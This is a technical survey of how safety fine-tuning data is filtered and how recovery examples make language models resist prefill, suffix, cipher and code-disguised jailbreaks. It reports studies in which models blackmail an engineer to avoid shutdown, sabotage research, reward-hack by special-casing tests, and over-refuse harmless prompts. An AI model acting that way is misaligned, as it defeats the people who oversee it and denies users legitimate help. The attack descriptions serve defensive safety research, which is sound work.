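Roboticists met this problem long before there were chat models. In imitation learning, a learner trains on a record of what an expert did in each state and then acts alone. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors compound, because each action changes the states that come next. In the version that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate, $T$ is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the learner $\pi$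 disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at an average rate of $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil, since $\epsilon$ doesn't measure how the learner behaves in states that the expert never reaches. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that it is tight, meaning that in some problems the total error does grow with the square of the length.

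With $T = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound allows 8 extra units of cost. The average run has 3.7 bad steps if every step after the first slip is also bad, but only 0.4 if the agent recovers at once from each slip. Recovery matters more in longer runs, since doubling the length to 40 steps raises those averages to 12.8 and 0.8.

Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states that it visits itself:

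$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly with $T$. If a mistake does lasting damage, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. So the improvement depends both on training in the right states and on the expert being able to correct mistakes.

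### DAgger

Ross and colleagues collect data from those states with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The trainer first fits a learner to the expert's own runs. The learner then acts, mistakes included, while the expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. The trainer adds these records to the earlier data, fits a new learner to all of it, and repeats. At the end, the trainer keeps the learner that does best on validation. In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit.

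The guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the learners has an average loss in its own states of no more than

$$\epsilon_N + O(1/T),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over all the states visited in the $N$ rounds. If the loss is at least as large as the task's cost, the total cost is then at most $T\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round, a bounded and strongly convex loss, and an expert whose share of the actions shrinks fast enough. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning a language model.

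The idea applies to language models more easily than the theorem does. For a language model, the state is the request plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. A refusal example records an expert's actions in the expert's own states, none of which contain the opening of a harmful response. A recovery example, like a DAgger record, shows what the expert would do in a state reached only through a mistake. DAgger uses the learner's own mistakes and collects new ones as the learner changes. Qi and colleagues instead take their openings from existing harmful responses, so their recovery data is off-policy.

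For safety, training on states the model wouldn't reach by itself may be an advantage. DAgger's guarantee concerns states that the learner reaches by itself, but an attacker can put the model in other states by prefilling its response. Data for resisting attacks has to cover the states an adversary would choose, and the model's own mistakes may be a poor guide to those.

Filtering can also remove whole requests, most likely those on which the model does worst. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a mathematics model repeatedly on the same problems and found that it almost always failed on about 18% of them. When they built their training data, they excluded any problem for which all 16 samples were wrong. Such a rule can exclude a request by chance even when the model sometimes responds acceptably. If it does so 5% of the time, 16 samples will contain no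 acceptable response 44% of the time.

Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of restoring some of the missing situations. They trained models on the same problems and correct solutions in two ways, either with the correct solution alone or with selected wrong attempts placed before it, joined by a short prompt to reflect. With about 15,000 examples, adding the wrong attempts raised average accuracy over six sets of problems from 27.9% to 34.0% for LLaMA3-8B, and by about 3 points for DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000 examples, the gains were about 3 points for LLaMA3-8B and about 2 points for DeepSeekMath-7B.

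This result gives some support to the view that a filter discards useful situations, but it isn't a clean test. The joined records are longer, so the second arm trained on more text per problem. The loss also wasn't masked on the wrong attempts, so part of the gain may come from training on them directly. Variety among the mistakes helped too. With the same number of wrong attempts, LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on the MATH problems when the attempts had reached different wrong answers and 40.7% when they had all reached the most common wrong answer.

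### Refusals need less variety than mathematics

Most of the evidence on lost variety comes from mathematics and code, where variety is useful in a way that it isn't for refusals. If a model solves a problem 16 times by different routes, a majority vote can correct individual errors. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical.

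Gai and colleagues offer a more general rule, that the value of variety depends on how many solutions a problem has. Rewarding responses that were unlikely under the base model helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on MATH500, where problems have few. Penalizing unlikely responses had the opposite effects. A plainly harmful request resembles a MATH500 problem, since the acceptable responses are all refusals. A model that refuses 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts, so a developer would want a filter to remove variety in whether the model refuses.

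The same is not true of the wording and content of refusals. In the burglary example, the drift towards curt refusals makes the model no safer, and a locked-out homeowner is no longer told to try a locksmith. The rule also leads to the opposite conclusion for borderline requests, which may have several good responses, including partial help. If the judge prefers refusals for these requests, each round of filtering will move the model further towards over-refusal.

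A narrow model also repeats its judge's mistakes more consistently. Karouzos and colleagues saw something similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Majority voting lowered accuracy for every model because its answers converged on the misconception. Neither they nor Skobelev and colleagues measured refusals, so we don't know how much variety a safety filter removes from refusals. The argument about missing situations applies more directly to safety data because it doesn't depend on how much variety a task needs.

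## How well does filtering for good behaviour work in safety training?

Anthropic tested success-only filtering directly while trying to fix a failure it calls agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies worked as agents with a goal and came across an unethical way to reach it. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The main test averages results from three kinds of scenario, in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

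They began by training on problems much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar scenarios, the model responded to them, and a second model judged the responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted. Training on these transcripts only cut the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, even though they all showed the right behaviour in situations close to the test. Selecting responses by their score from a preference model, the kind of model that supplies rewards in reinforcement learning, worked even less well.

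Next they changed how they sampled the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up an assistant's role. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They again kept only transcripts in which the model resisted, and deleted the added instructions before training. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Teaching Claude why*, describes this step as rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values, but according to the extended version, the deliberation came from sampling under the extra instructions.

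| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Responses that resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Responses that resisted, sampled with added instructions | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 15% and 3% runs are close to a matched comparison. They used variants of the same scenarios and filtered for the same behaviour, and the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But the instructions both asked for careful thought and named values such as transparency, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation.

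The experiment shows that filtered demonstrations can achieve little even when they closely resemble the test. It doesn't show that failures would have helped, because no arm added failures or recoveries.

### Why the filtered responses taught so little

Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in a response matter more than the action. In one response sampled without added instructions, an AI system that inspects fishing vessels competes with a rival. It argues at length that the rival's methods are dangerous, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence. In a response to a similar dilemma, sampled with the instructions, the model goes through its obligations, saying that it opposes deception and that changing the performance data would falsify a record. A judge that checks only whether the model resisted will pass both responses.

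A statistical explanation is also possible, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test it. If the judge makes no mistakes, filtering makes every passing response more common by the same factor, 1 divided by the pass rate. If Sonnet 4 gave in as often in the training scenarios as in the test, about 78% of its responses passed, so training only had to make each kept response 1.28 times as likely. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, most of which the model would have written anyway. A model that learned the difference perfectly would never give in on those scenarios, but the difference is small and easy to miss among so many tokens. Responses sampled under added instructions differ from the model's usual ones in many more places, so they give the model more to learn from.

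### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios close to the test can also make the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic hadn't trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approval, and explains why the people responsible for the grid should make the decision. The assistant only gives advice and never has to resist a temptation of its own.

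A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of tempting scenarios.

To make the advice set, Claude drafted the user's message and improved it. It then wrote a response under instructions to follow the constitution (Anthropic's description of how its models should think and behave), and rewrote that response with the relevant passage in view. Without the final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, so sampling under extra instructions isn't always enough to make good training data. Skipping the improvements to the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

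Anthropic also found that it could improve behaviour without demonstrations. It trained a model on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The starting rates and amounts of data differ too much to compare this result directly with that of the advice set. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

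In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning the same, but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Scores on the tempting scenarios then improved somewhat faster. This supports their view that the original failures occurred partly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools.

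### When a model's own safe responses are enough

Filtering a model's own responses worked much better in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* by Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026). They took 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts that use role play and similar framings to get past a model's refusals. For each request, they sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. They used the share of harmful responses to measure each prompt's difficulty.

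Gupta and colleagues excluded 2,607 prompts to which the model responded safely every time, since there were no failures to learn from, and five to which it responded harmfully every time, since there was no safe response to copy. They paired each of the remaining 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe responses, chosen at random. They then compared training on the hardest half of these prompts with training on a random half, using the same response for a given prompt in both runs. They repeated the procedure with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

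| Training data | 8B: attack success rate | 8B: refusals of harmless look-alikes | 3B: attack success rate | 3B: refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
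| Random half, plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

The attack success rate fell to 1–3%, though training on ordinary harmless prompts accounted for some of the drop on the smaller model. The models also refused more harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and from about 5% to 32–55% on plainly harmless ones.

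The filter helps to explain the over-refusal. The judges checked only for harm, so a refusal would normally pass. Every prompt in these two sets was a harmful request in the form of a jailbreak, so a model could fit the data by refusing anything with that form. Including harmless prompts in the same form would have penalised this shortcut.

Gupta and colleagues then added harmless examples, alternating each harmful prompt with a harmless look-alike that the model had answered. They kept the harmful examples and their order unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added examples and the extra training they brought. On the look-alikes shown in the table, adding the harmless examples undid 57% of the increase in refusals for the 8B model trained on the hardest half and 86% for the one trained on a random half. For the 3B model, the figures were 31% and 51%. The attack success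 rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues say that the mixed runs achieve strictly better trade-offs than the unmixed ones, but neither kind does better on both measures. On WildGuardMix, another set of adversarial prompts, the 8B model's attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 4.4% after the mixed run on a random half. In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest prompts lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points. The results come from one family of models, and the paper lists a single random seed.

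It isn't obvious why a model's own safe responses worked so well here and so poorly for Anthropic. The failure rate doesn't explain the difference, because the 8B model's responses to the usable prompts were harmful about 21% of the time on average, close to Sonnet 4's 22%, and a random half of those prompts was enough to cut the attack success rate sharply. The position of the decision in the text is a more likely explanation, though this is again an inference. Refusals tend to open in similar ways, so each record trains the model on the same few early tokens. In an agent's transcript, the decision not to blackmail someone may come after pages of planning, in words that change with the scenario.

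If this is right, the concentration that makes refusals easy to learn also makes them easy to overapply. It could also leave the safety shallow, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and colleagues tested complete adversarial prompts rather than prefills, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Stricter filters and better responses

The filtered responses can also come from a stronger model. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 training examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They removed duplicates from about 530,000 harmful instructions, which left about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then wrote the reasoning and answer for each instruction with a relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks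 on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources.

They fine-tuned five reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average share of safe responses across four benchmarks rose from 54% to 94%, while average accuracy on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell by 1.1 points. To see how much the strict filter contributed, they also trained the two smallest models on 1,000 examples with middling scores.

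| Training data | Safe responses, 1.5B model | Safe responses, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier safety set | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples with middling scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples with high scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Averaged over the two models, training on the middling examples produced about three-quarters of the total gain. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the strictest filter, though that filter cut the remaining unsafe responses by more than half. The two STAR-1 sets came from the same process but may contain different requests. SafeChain differs in its requests, its teacher model and its lack of explicit policies, so the comparison with it is weaker evidence about filtering.

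In both STAR-1 and Anthropic's more successful runs, a model wrote responses while shown written principles, and the training data included the responses but not the principles. The filter then chose among responses that were already better than those the trained model would have written without help.

Written reasoning doesn't help every model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1, the share of safe responses from the 7B reasoning model fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. For an ordinary 7B chat model, the same change raised the share from 93.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's gains came from reasons in the visible response, with Claude's separate thinking mode turned off, so they don't clearly contradict this result. A plainly harmful request may also need less explanation than a dilemma in which an agent's own goal favours the wrong action.

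STAR-1 also made models over-refuse. On XSTest, two models trained on it answered an average of 68.9% of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Replacing the responses that fail

SafeChain is an extreme case of a filter that drops difficult requests, because it kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. *UnsafeChain* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2025) took the opposite approach. It selected prompts that drew unsafe responses from an 8B reasoning model, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite those responses with safe reasoning and a safe answer, and checked the results with a safety classifier. The dataset has 13,604 examples, including about 3,400 on mathematics, code, factual questions and general alignment.

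Each record in Tomar and colleagues' data contains only the prompt, the new reasoning and the safe answer. They say the data teaches models to recover from unsafe output, but the records aren't recovery examples because they leave out the unsafe response. The data restores missing requests, but not the contexts in which a response has already gone wrong.

To compare the approaches on datasets of the same size, Tomar and colleagues selected 1,000 examples whose original responses had been unsafe or contained invented facts. They say this subset beat STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons (12 measures on each of three models), but their published scores give 15 wins for the subset, 17 for STAR-1 and four ties. The full set beat STAR-1 in 25 of the 36, but it is more than 13 times as large and includes training examples from five of the benchmarks.

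The training method also put STAR-1 at a disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues updated all of the 7B model's weights over five passes through the data, its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.1% to 99.0%. Tomar and colleagues used the same base model and dataset but made only two passes with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and the share of safe responses went from 32.0% to 31.0%. Because STAR-1 had almost no effect in their setup, the comparison can't show that its examples are worse than the alternative.

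A comparison within UnsafeChain gives better evidence for using difficult prompts. Training on the 1,000 selected examples led to more safe responses than training on 1,000 random ones in seven of nine results on three adversarial benchmarks. The largest gaps were on the 8B model, where 73.6% of responses to WildJailbreak prompts were safe with the selected examples, compared with 65.6% with the random ones. But 900 of the selected examples used adversarial or harmful prompts, compared with roughly 750 in a typical random sample, so the benefit may come partly from more safety data. RECAP, a method that trains reasoning models to recover from flawed reasoning, addresses the separate question of whether recoveries do better than STAR-1.

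### Bad tendencies that survive the filter

Besides removing too much, a filter can let through text that carries a bad tendency. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) reports an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on short programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could solve the problem honestly and fail that test, or cheat by writing a special case to pass it.

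The experimenters first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats with an automated judge and manual checks, which left 146 honest examples. They then trained the model on these in two ways, with the instruction to pass the tests either kept in the prompt or removed.

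Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in the prompt made the model cheat less often. Training on the same solutions with the instruction removed made it cheat more often than before on new problems from the same source. The post calls this change of prompt re-contextualization.

The honest responses still showed traces of the deleted instruction. Half mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model considers adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, but then writes the correct program. That reasoning looks like a reaction to being told to pass the tests when the original instruction is in the prompt, but once the instruction is deleted, the model learns to raise the idea of working around a test unprompted.

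The effect depended on how often a model cheated before training. When the experimenters trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses with the instruction removed, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Filtering for honest answers can therefore help a model that often cheats, even if the reasoning in those answers limits the benefit.

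Anthropic's system-prompt experiment used the same procedure, but with an instruction to respect rules and admit uncertainty instead of an instruction to cheat. In both experiments, the trainers sampled responses under the instruction, kept those with acceptable outcomes and removed the instruction before training. The model still tended to cheat after training in the first experiment, whereas misaligned behaviour became rarer in Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues also describe putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved responses during training. They say this reduces misalignment further because the model learns to behave well despite the instruction.

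These results suggest that developers who filter responses should also record the prompts that produced them. The evidence for harm is narrower than the evidence for benefit, since it comes from 146 examples in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The post also doesn't test the most direct remedy, which is to train only on the programs by deleting the reasoning or masking it from the loss.

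## How are recovery examples built, and do they work?

A filter that checks every step removes responses that go wrong and then recover, and a model with well-trained refusals rarely writes them, so developers who want such examples have to construct them. Qi and colleagues (2024) join the start of a harmful response to a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does the same and adds a second loss that trains the model to refuse at every point in the harmful response. Both methods leave the harmful opening in the finished response, unlike designs that give the model a special token for discarding it.

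### Joining a harmful opening to a refusal

Qi and colleagues began with 256 harmful requests, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and made sure none appeared in their tests. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they planned to train, to generate a refusal to each request. They generated the harmful responses with a copy of that model whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning.

Each time a request $x$ comes up in training, the program draws a number $k$. Half the time $k$ is zero, and the record is an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and the model reads the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response $h$ before training on the refusal $r$. To stop the model from changing in other ways, Qi and colleagues mix in ordinary instructions $x'$ from Alpaca, a public instruction set, with answers $y'$ that the model itself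 wrote before this training. The objective is to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data and $\alpha$ is 0.2. In practice each batch holds 16 safety records and 64 ordinary ones.

Ten passes through 256 requests give only 2,560 safety records. About 1,280 of these contain a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each value of $k$, so what the model learns at one depth has to carry over to others.

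| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, 330-request benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, 330-request benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds and adds to the end of the request. The other two attacks are the prefills and the sampling under varied settings that had worked well on the original chat model. The trained model also diverged much further from the base model over the later tokens of harmful responses, as Qi and colleagues intended. Its general usefulness fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate dropped from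 51.8% to 49.5%.

At every length tested, recovery training cut the success rate of prefills by more than 90%. Prefills are also the test most like the training data, although a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the test openings and a jailbroken Llama wrote the training ones. The suffix results are more surprising, since the training data contains no suffixes. Qi and colleagues explain that the search for a suffix usually aims only to make the model open with something like "Sure, here is". If the model can recover from that opening, the suffix achieves less. They ran the search ten times against each model and reported the three most successful runs, so the lower rate doesn't come from reusing suffixes made for the original model.

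### The missing control

The June 2024 version of the paper compares the recovery-trained model only with the initial model, and not with one trained on the same refusals with $k$ always set to zero. The recovery-trained model therefore differs from its baseline both in having seen harmful openings and in having had about 160 further updates on a mixture that included ordinary refusals.

The extra refusals could explain part of the improvement. Repeated sampling works when the model occasionally fails to open with its usual refusal, and more training on that opening would make such failures rarer. The extra refusals are less likely to explain the prefill results, because a prefilled response is already past the point where an ordinary refusal begins. But training on the first token also affects predictions at later positions, so only the missing control could show how much the extra refusals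 contributed.

Qi and colleagues had no access to the data that Meta used to align Llama 2, so they added recovery examples to a finished chat model instead of including them from the start. They call this suboptimal, and it leaves open how well recovery examples work as part of a full safety training run.

### Training a refusal at every position

To test their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), Yuan and colleagues took 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe responses, and a maliciously fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 edited the harmful responses for grammar and variety and removed any safety warnings. Yuan and colleagues combined this data with 60,000 ordinary instructions and used it to train base models, which had not been instruction-tuned.

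For each request, DeRTa minimises the sum of two losses:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

The first loss is the one Qi and colleagues use, except that $k$ can fall anywhere in the harmful response, so long openings are common and few of these records are ordinary refusals. The second loss trains the model to write "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful response, given the harmful text so far. Yuan and colleagues call this Reinforced Transition Optimization, but it is supervised training and involves no reward.

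A 200-token harmful response trains the switch to a refusal at one position under the first loss and at 200 positions under the second. The second loss also weakens the harmful continuation directly, because next-token probabilities add up to 1 and making "sorry" more likely makes other tokens less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model has a 5% chance of breaking off at each harmful token. The chance that it gets through 50 such tokens is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A model that refuses only at the start has no such protection once it has begun a harmful response.

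Yuan and colleagues mask the harmful tokens in both losses so that the model doesn't learn to write harmful content and then safe content. In the second loss, the target at every position is "sorry" instead of the harmful token that came next.

### The closest thing to a matched test

Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA3-70B on refusals only, with each loss alone, and with both losses together. They then tried six attacks and had people judge whether the responses were harmful. Black-box attacks require only prompting the model, while white-box attacks require more access.

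| Attack | Refusals only | Harmful prefixes | "Sorry" at every position | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Jailbreak templates from a public website | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Role play with a supposed cipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Average, black-box* | *63.6%* | *55.8%* | *17.6%* | *11.8%* |
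| Request recast as text to complete | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompts evolved by a search program | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| *Average, white-box* | *84.5%* | *30.5%* | *8.5%* | *3.0%* |

Harmful prefixes alone helped a lot against white-box attacks but did almost nothing against code-disguised or rewritten requests. The apparent increases there were only four more successes out of 200 prompts and one more out of 50, so they are best read as no change. Nearly all of the fall in the black-box average came from the cipher attack.

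Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure on disguised code to its distance from the training data. The model may have learned to stop when its text reads like an ordinary harmful answer, which an answer hidden in a program doesn't. Training at every position reduced the success rate on these prompts to 28.0%, which suggests that much more practice at recovering can help the skill carry over to an unfamiliar format.

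Each DeRTa record contains two responses, so Yuan and colleagues gave the refusal-only model 6,000 refusals instead of 3,000 to keep the comparison fair. That model saw at least as much safety data as the others, so a shortage of refusals can't explain its poor results. But it saw different requests, so the match isn't perfect. The results also come from a single table, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token, and there were no repeated training runs to show how much the numbers vary.

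The ablation also doesn't show exactly why the second loss is so much stronger. The second loss covers more positions, but it also puts all its weight on the first word of the refusal. The first loss puts most of its weight on the rest of the refusal, which the model can already predict once it has written "Sorry". A fairer test of position coverage would put the same total weight on that first word in both arms.

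Overall gains were similar on other models. With both losses, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from 79.1% to 8.7% on Mistral's 8×7B model and from 70.6% to 8.8% on LLaMA3-70B. Average scores on three helpfulness tests changed by no more than half a point, but over-refusal became much more common. Adding DeRTa to Meta's instruction-tuned 70B model lowered the average attack success rate from 34.9% to 2.2% and lowered helpfulness by about two points.

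### Does the model write something harmful before it refuses?

Training a model to refuse late could teach it to give part of the answer first. Yuan and colleagues' ordinary scoring wouldn't always catch this, because it accepts responses with too little information to carry out the harmful task. A response that gave two useful steps and then apologised might pass.

After training, refusals came later in the response. In the refusal-only model, about 20% of refusals started after the beginning of the response, compared with 50% to 55% in models trained with the new losses. In models trained with "sorry" at every position, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal after the thirtieth token.

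To see what came before those refusals, Yuan and colleagues scored the 70B model's responses again under a stricter rule that allowed no harmful step or information. An empty opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" still counted as safe if an apology followed at once. The attack success rates barely changed, so when the model refused, it almost always did so before giving a harmful step. This is good evidence that the masking worked as intended, at least on these attacks. In one example of a late refusal, the user's prompt includes a scripted phrase announcing that the rules no longer apply, and the model repeats the phrase and then declines.

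### Preference training with the same harmful text

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the gains came simply from showing the model harmful responses, in which case preference training should work as well. They used the same safe and harmful responses as pairs for DPO, starting from a model that had already had standard safety training. On LLaMA3-70B, DPO reduced the success of most attacks but not of requests disguised as code. It helped little on LLaMA3-8B, where the average success rate over five attacks was 57.3% with refusal-only training, 51.2% with DPO and 9.6% with DeRTa.

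The two methods differ in more than the loss. DPO ran for an extra epoch after standard training. It also needed rejected answers for the ordinary instructions too, and Yuan and colleagues took these from a much smaller model. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a model can satisfy the DPO loss mostly by changing how its responses begin.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found a further reason in the gradient. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, DPO multiplies its push on both by

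$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is again the change in a response's log probability since training began. At the start $w$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Zhao and colleagues use, a gap of 10 between the two changes brings $w$ down to about 0.007. The harmful response can supply that whole gap by becoming about 22,000 times less likely, after which DPO almost stops training the refusal even if it is no more likely than before. Supervised training on the refusal has no such cut-off.

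Their measurements support this, since the DPO model gave the words of a safe response a lower probability after a harmful opening than the original model did. Kumar, Smith and Yadav, in the 2026 study described earlier, got much better results against prefills by training on preference pairs in stages and resetting the reference model each time. Each reset returns $w$ to 0.5, so the weakness that Zhao and colleagues identify may come from the usual way of running DPO more than from preference data itself.

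### Tests by other groups

Zhao and colleagues also independently tested recovery examples. One of their training runs is equivalent to Qi and colleagues' method, and they applied it to two newer models.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefill | 54.7% | 7.1% | 34.6% | 1.0% |
| Optimised suffix | 30.7% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 15.6% |
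| Prompts evolved by a search program | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Conversation over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 50.5% |

The defence against prefills replicates well, but the benefit against suffixes is smaller and, on Gemma, close to zero. Attacks that build towards a harmful request over several turns succeeded about as often as before. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had no conversations of that kind. Yuan and colleagues also used only single exchanges and say they haven't verified that their method extends to longer conversations.

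These figures again compare the trained models with the originals, so they don't separate the effect of recovery examples from that of extra safety training. Comparing DPO with and without harmful openings in its data comes closer. Models trained with the openings resisted prefills much better, while those trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew longer.

Zhao and colleagues then combined the recovery loss with a penalty on harmful responses, and in another version also gave more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". On Llama-3-8B, the weighting reduced the success rate of prefill attacks from 5.5% to 3.4%. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 52.5% to 34.7%, the largest improvement against those attacks in their experiments on that model. This gives some support to the idea that DeRTa's second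 loss works partly because of the weight it puts on the first word of a refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues proposed the weighted method themselves, so it still needs the kind of independent testing they gave Qi and colleagues' method.

Protection can also carry over imperfectly in the other direction, from prompt attacks to prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence against prompt attacks and tests it on prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Across five models, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three models ended at or below 5.5%, but Llama3-8B stayed above 83%. Resisting disguised prompts and recovering from a bad opening seem to be related skills that a model can learn separately.

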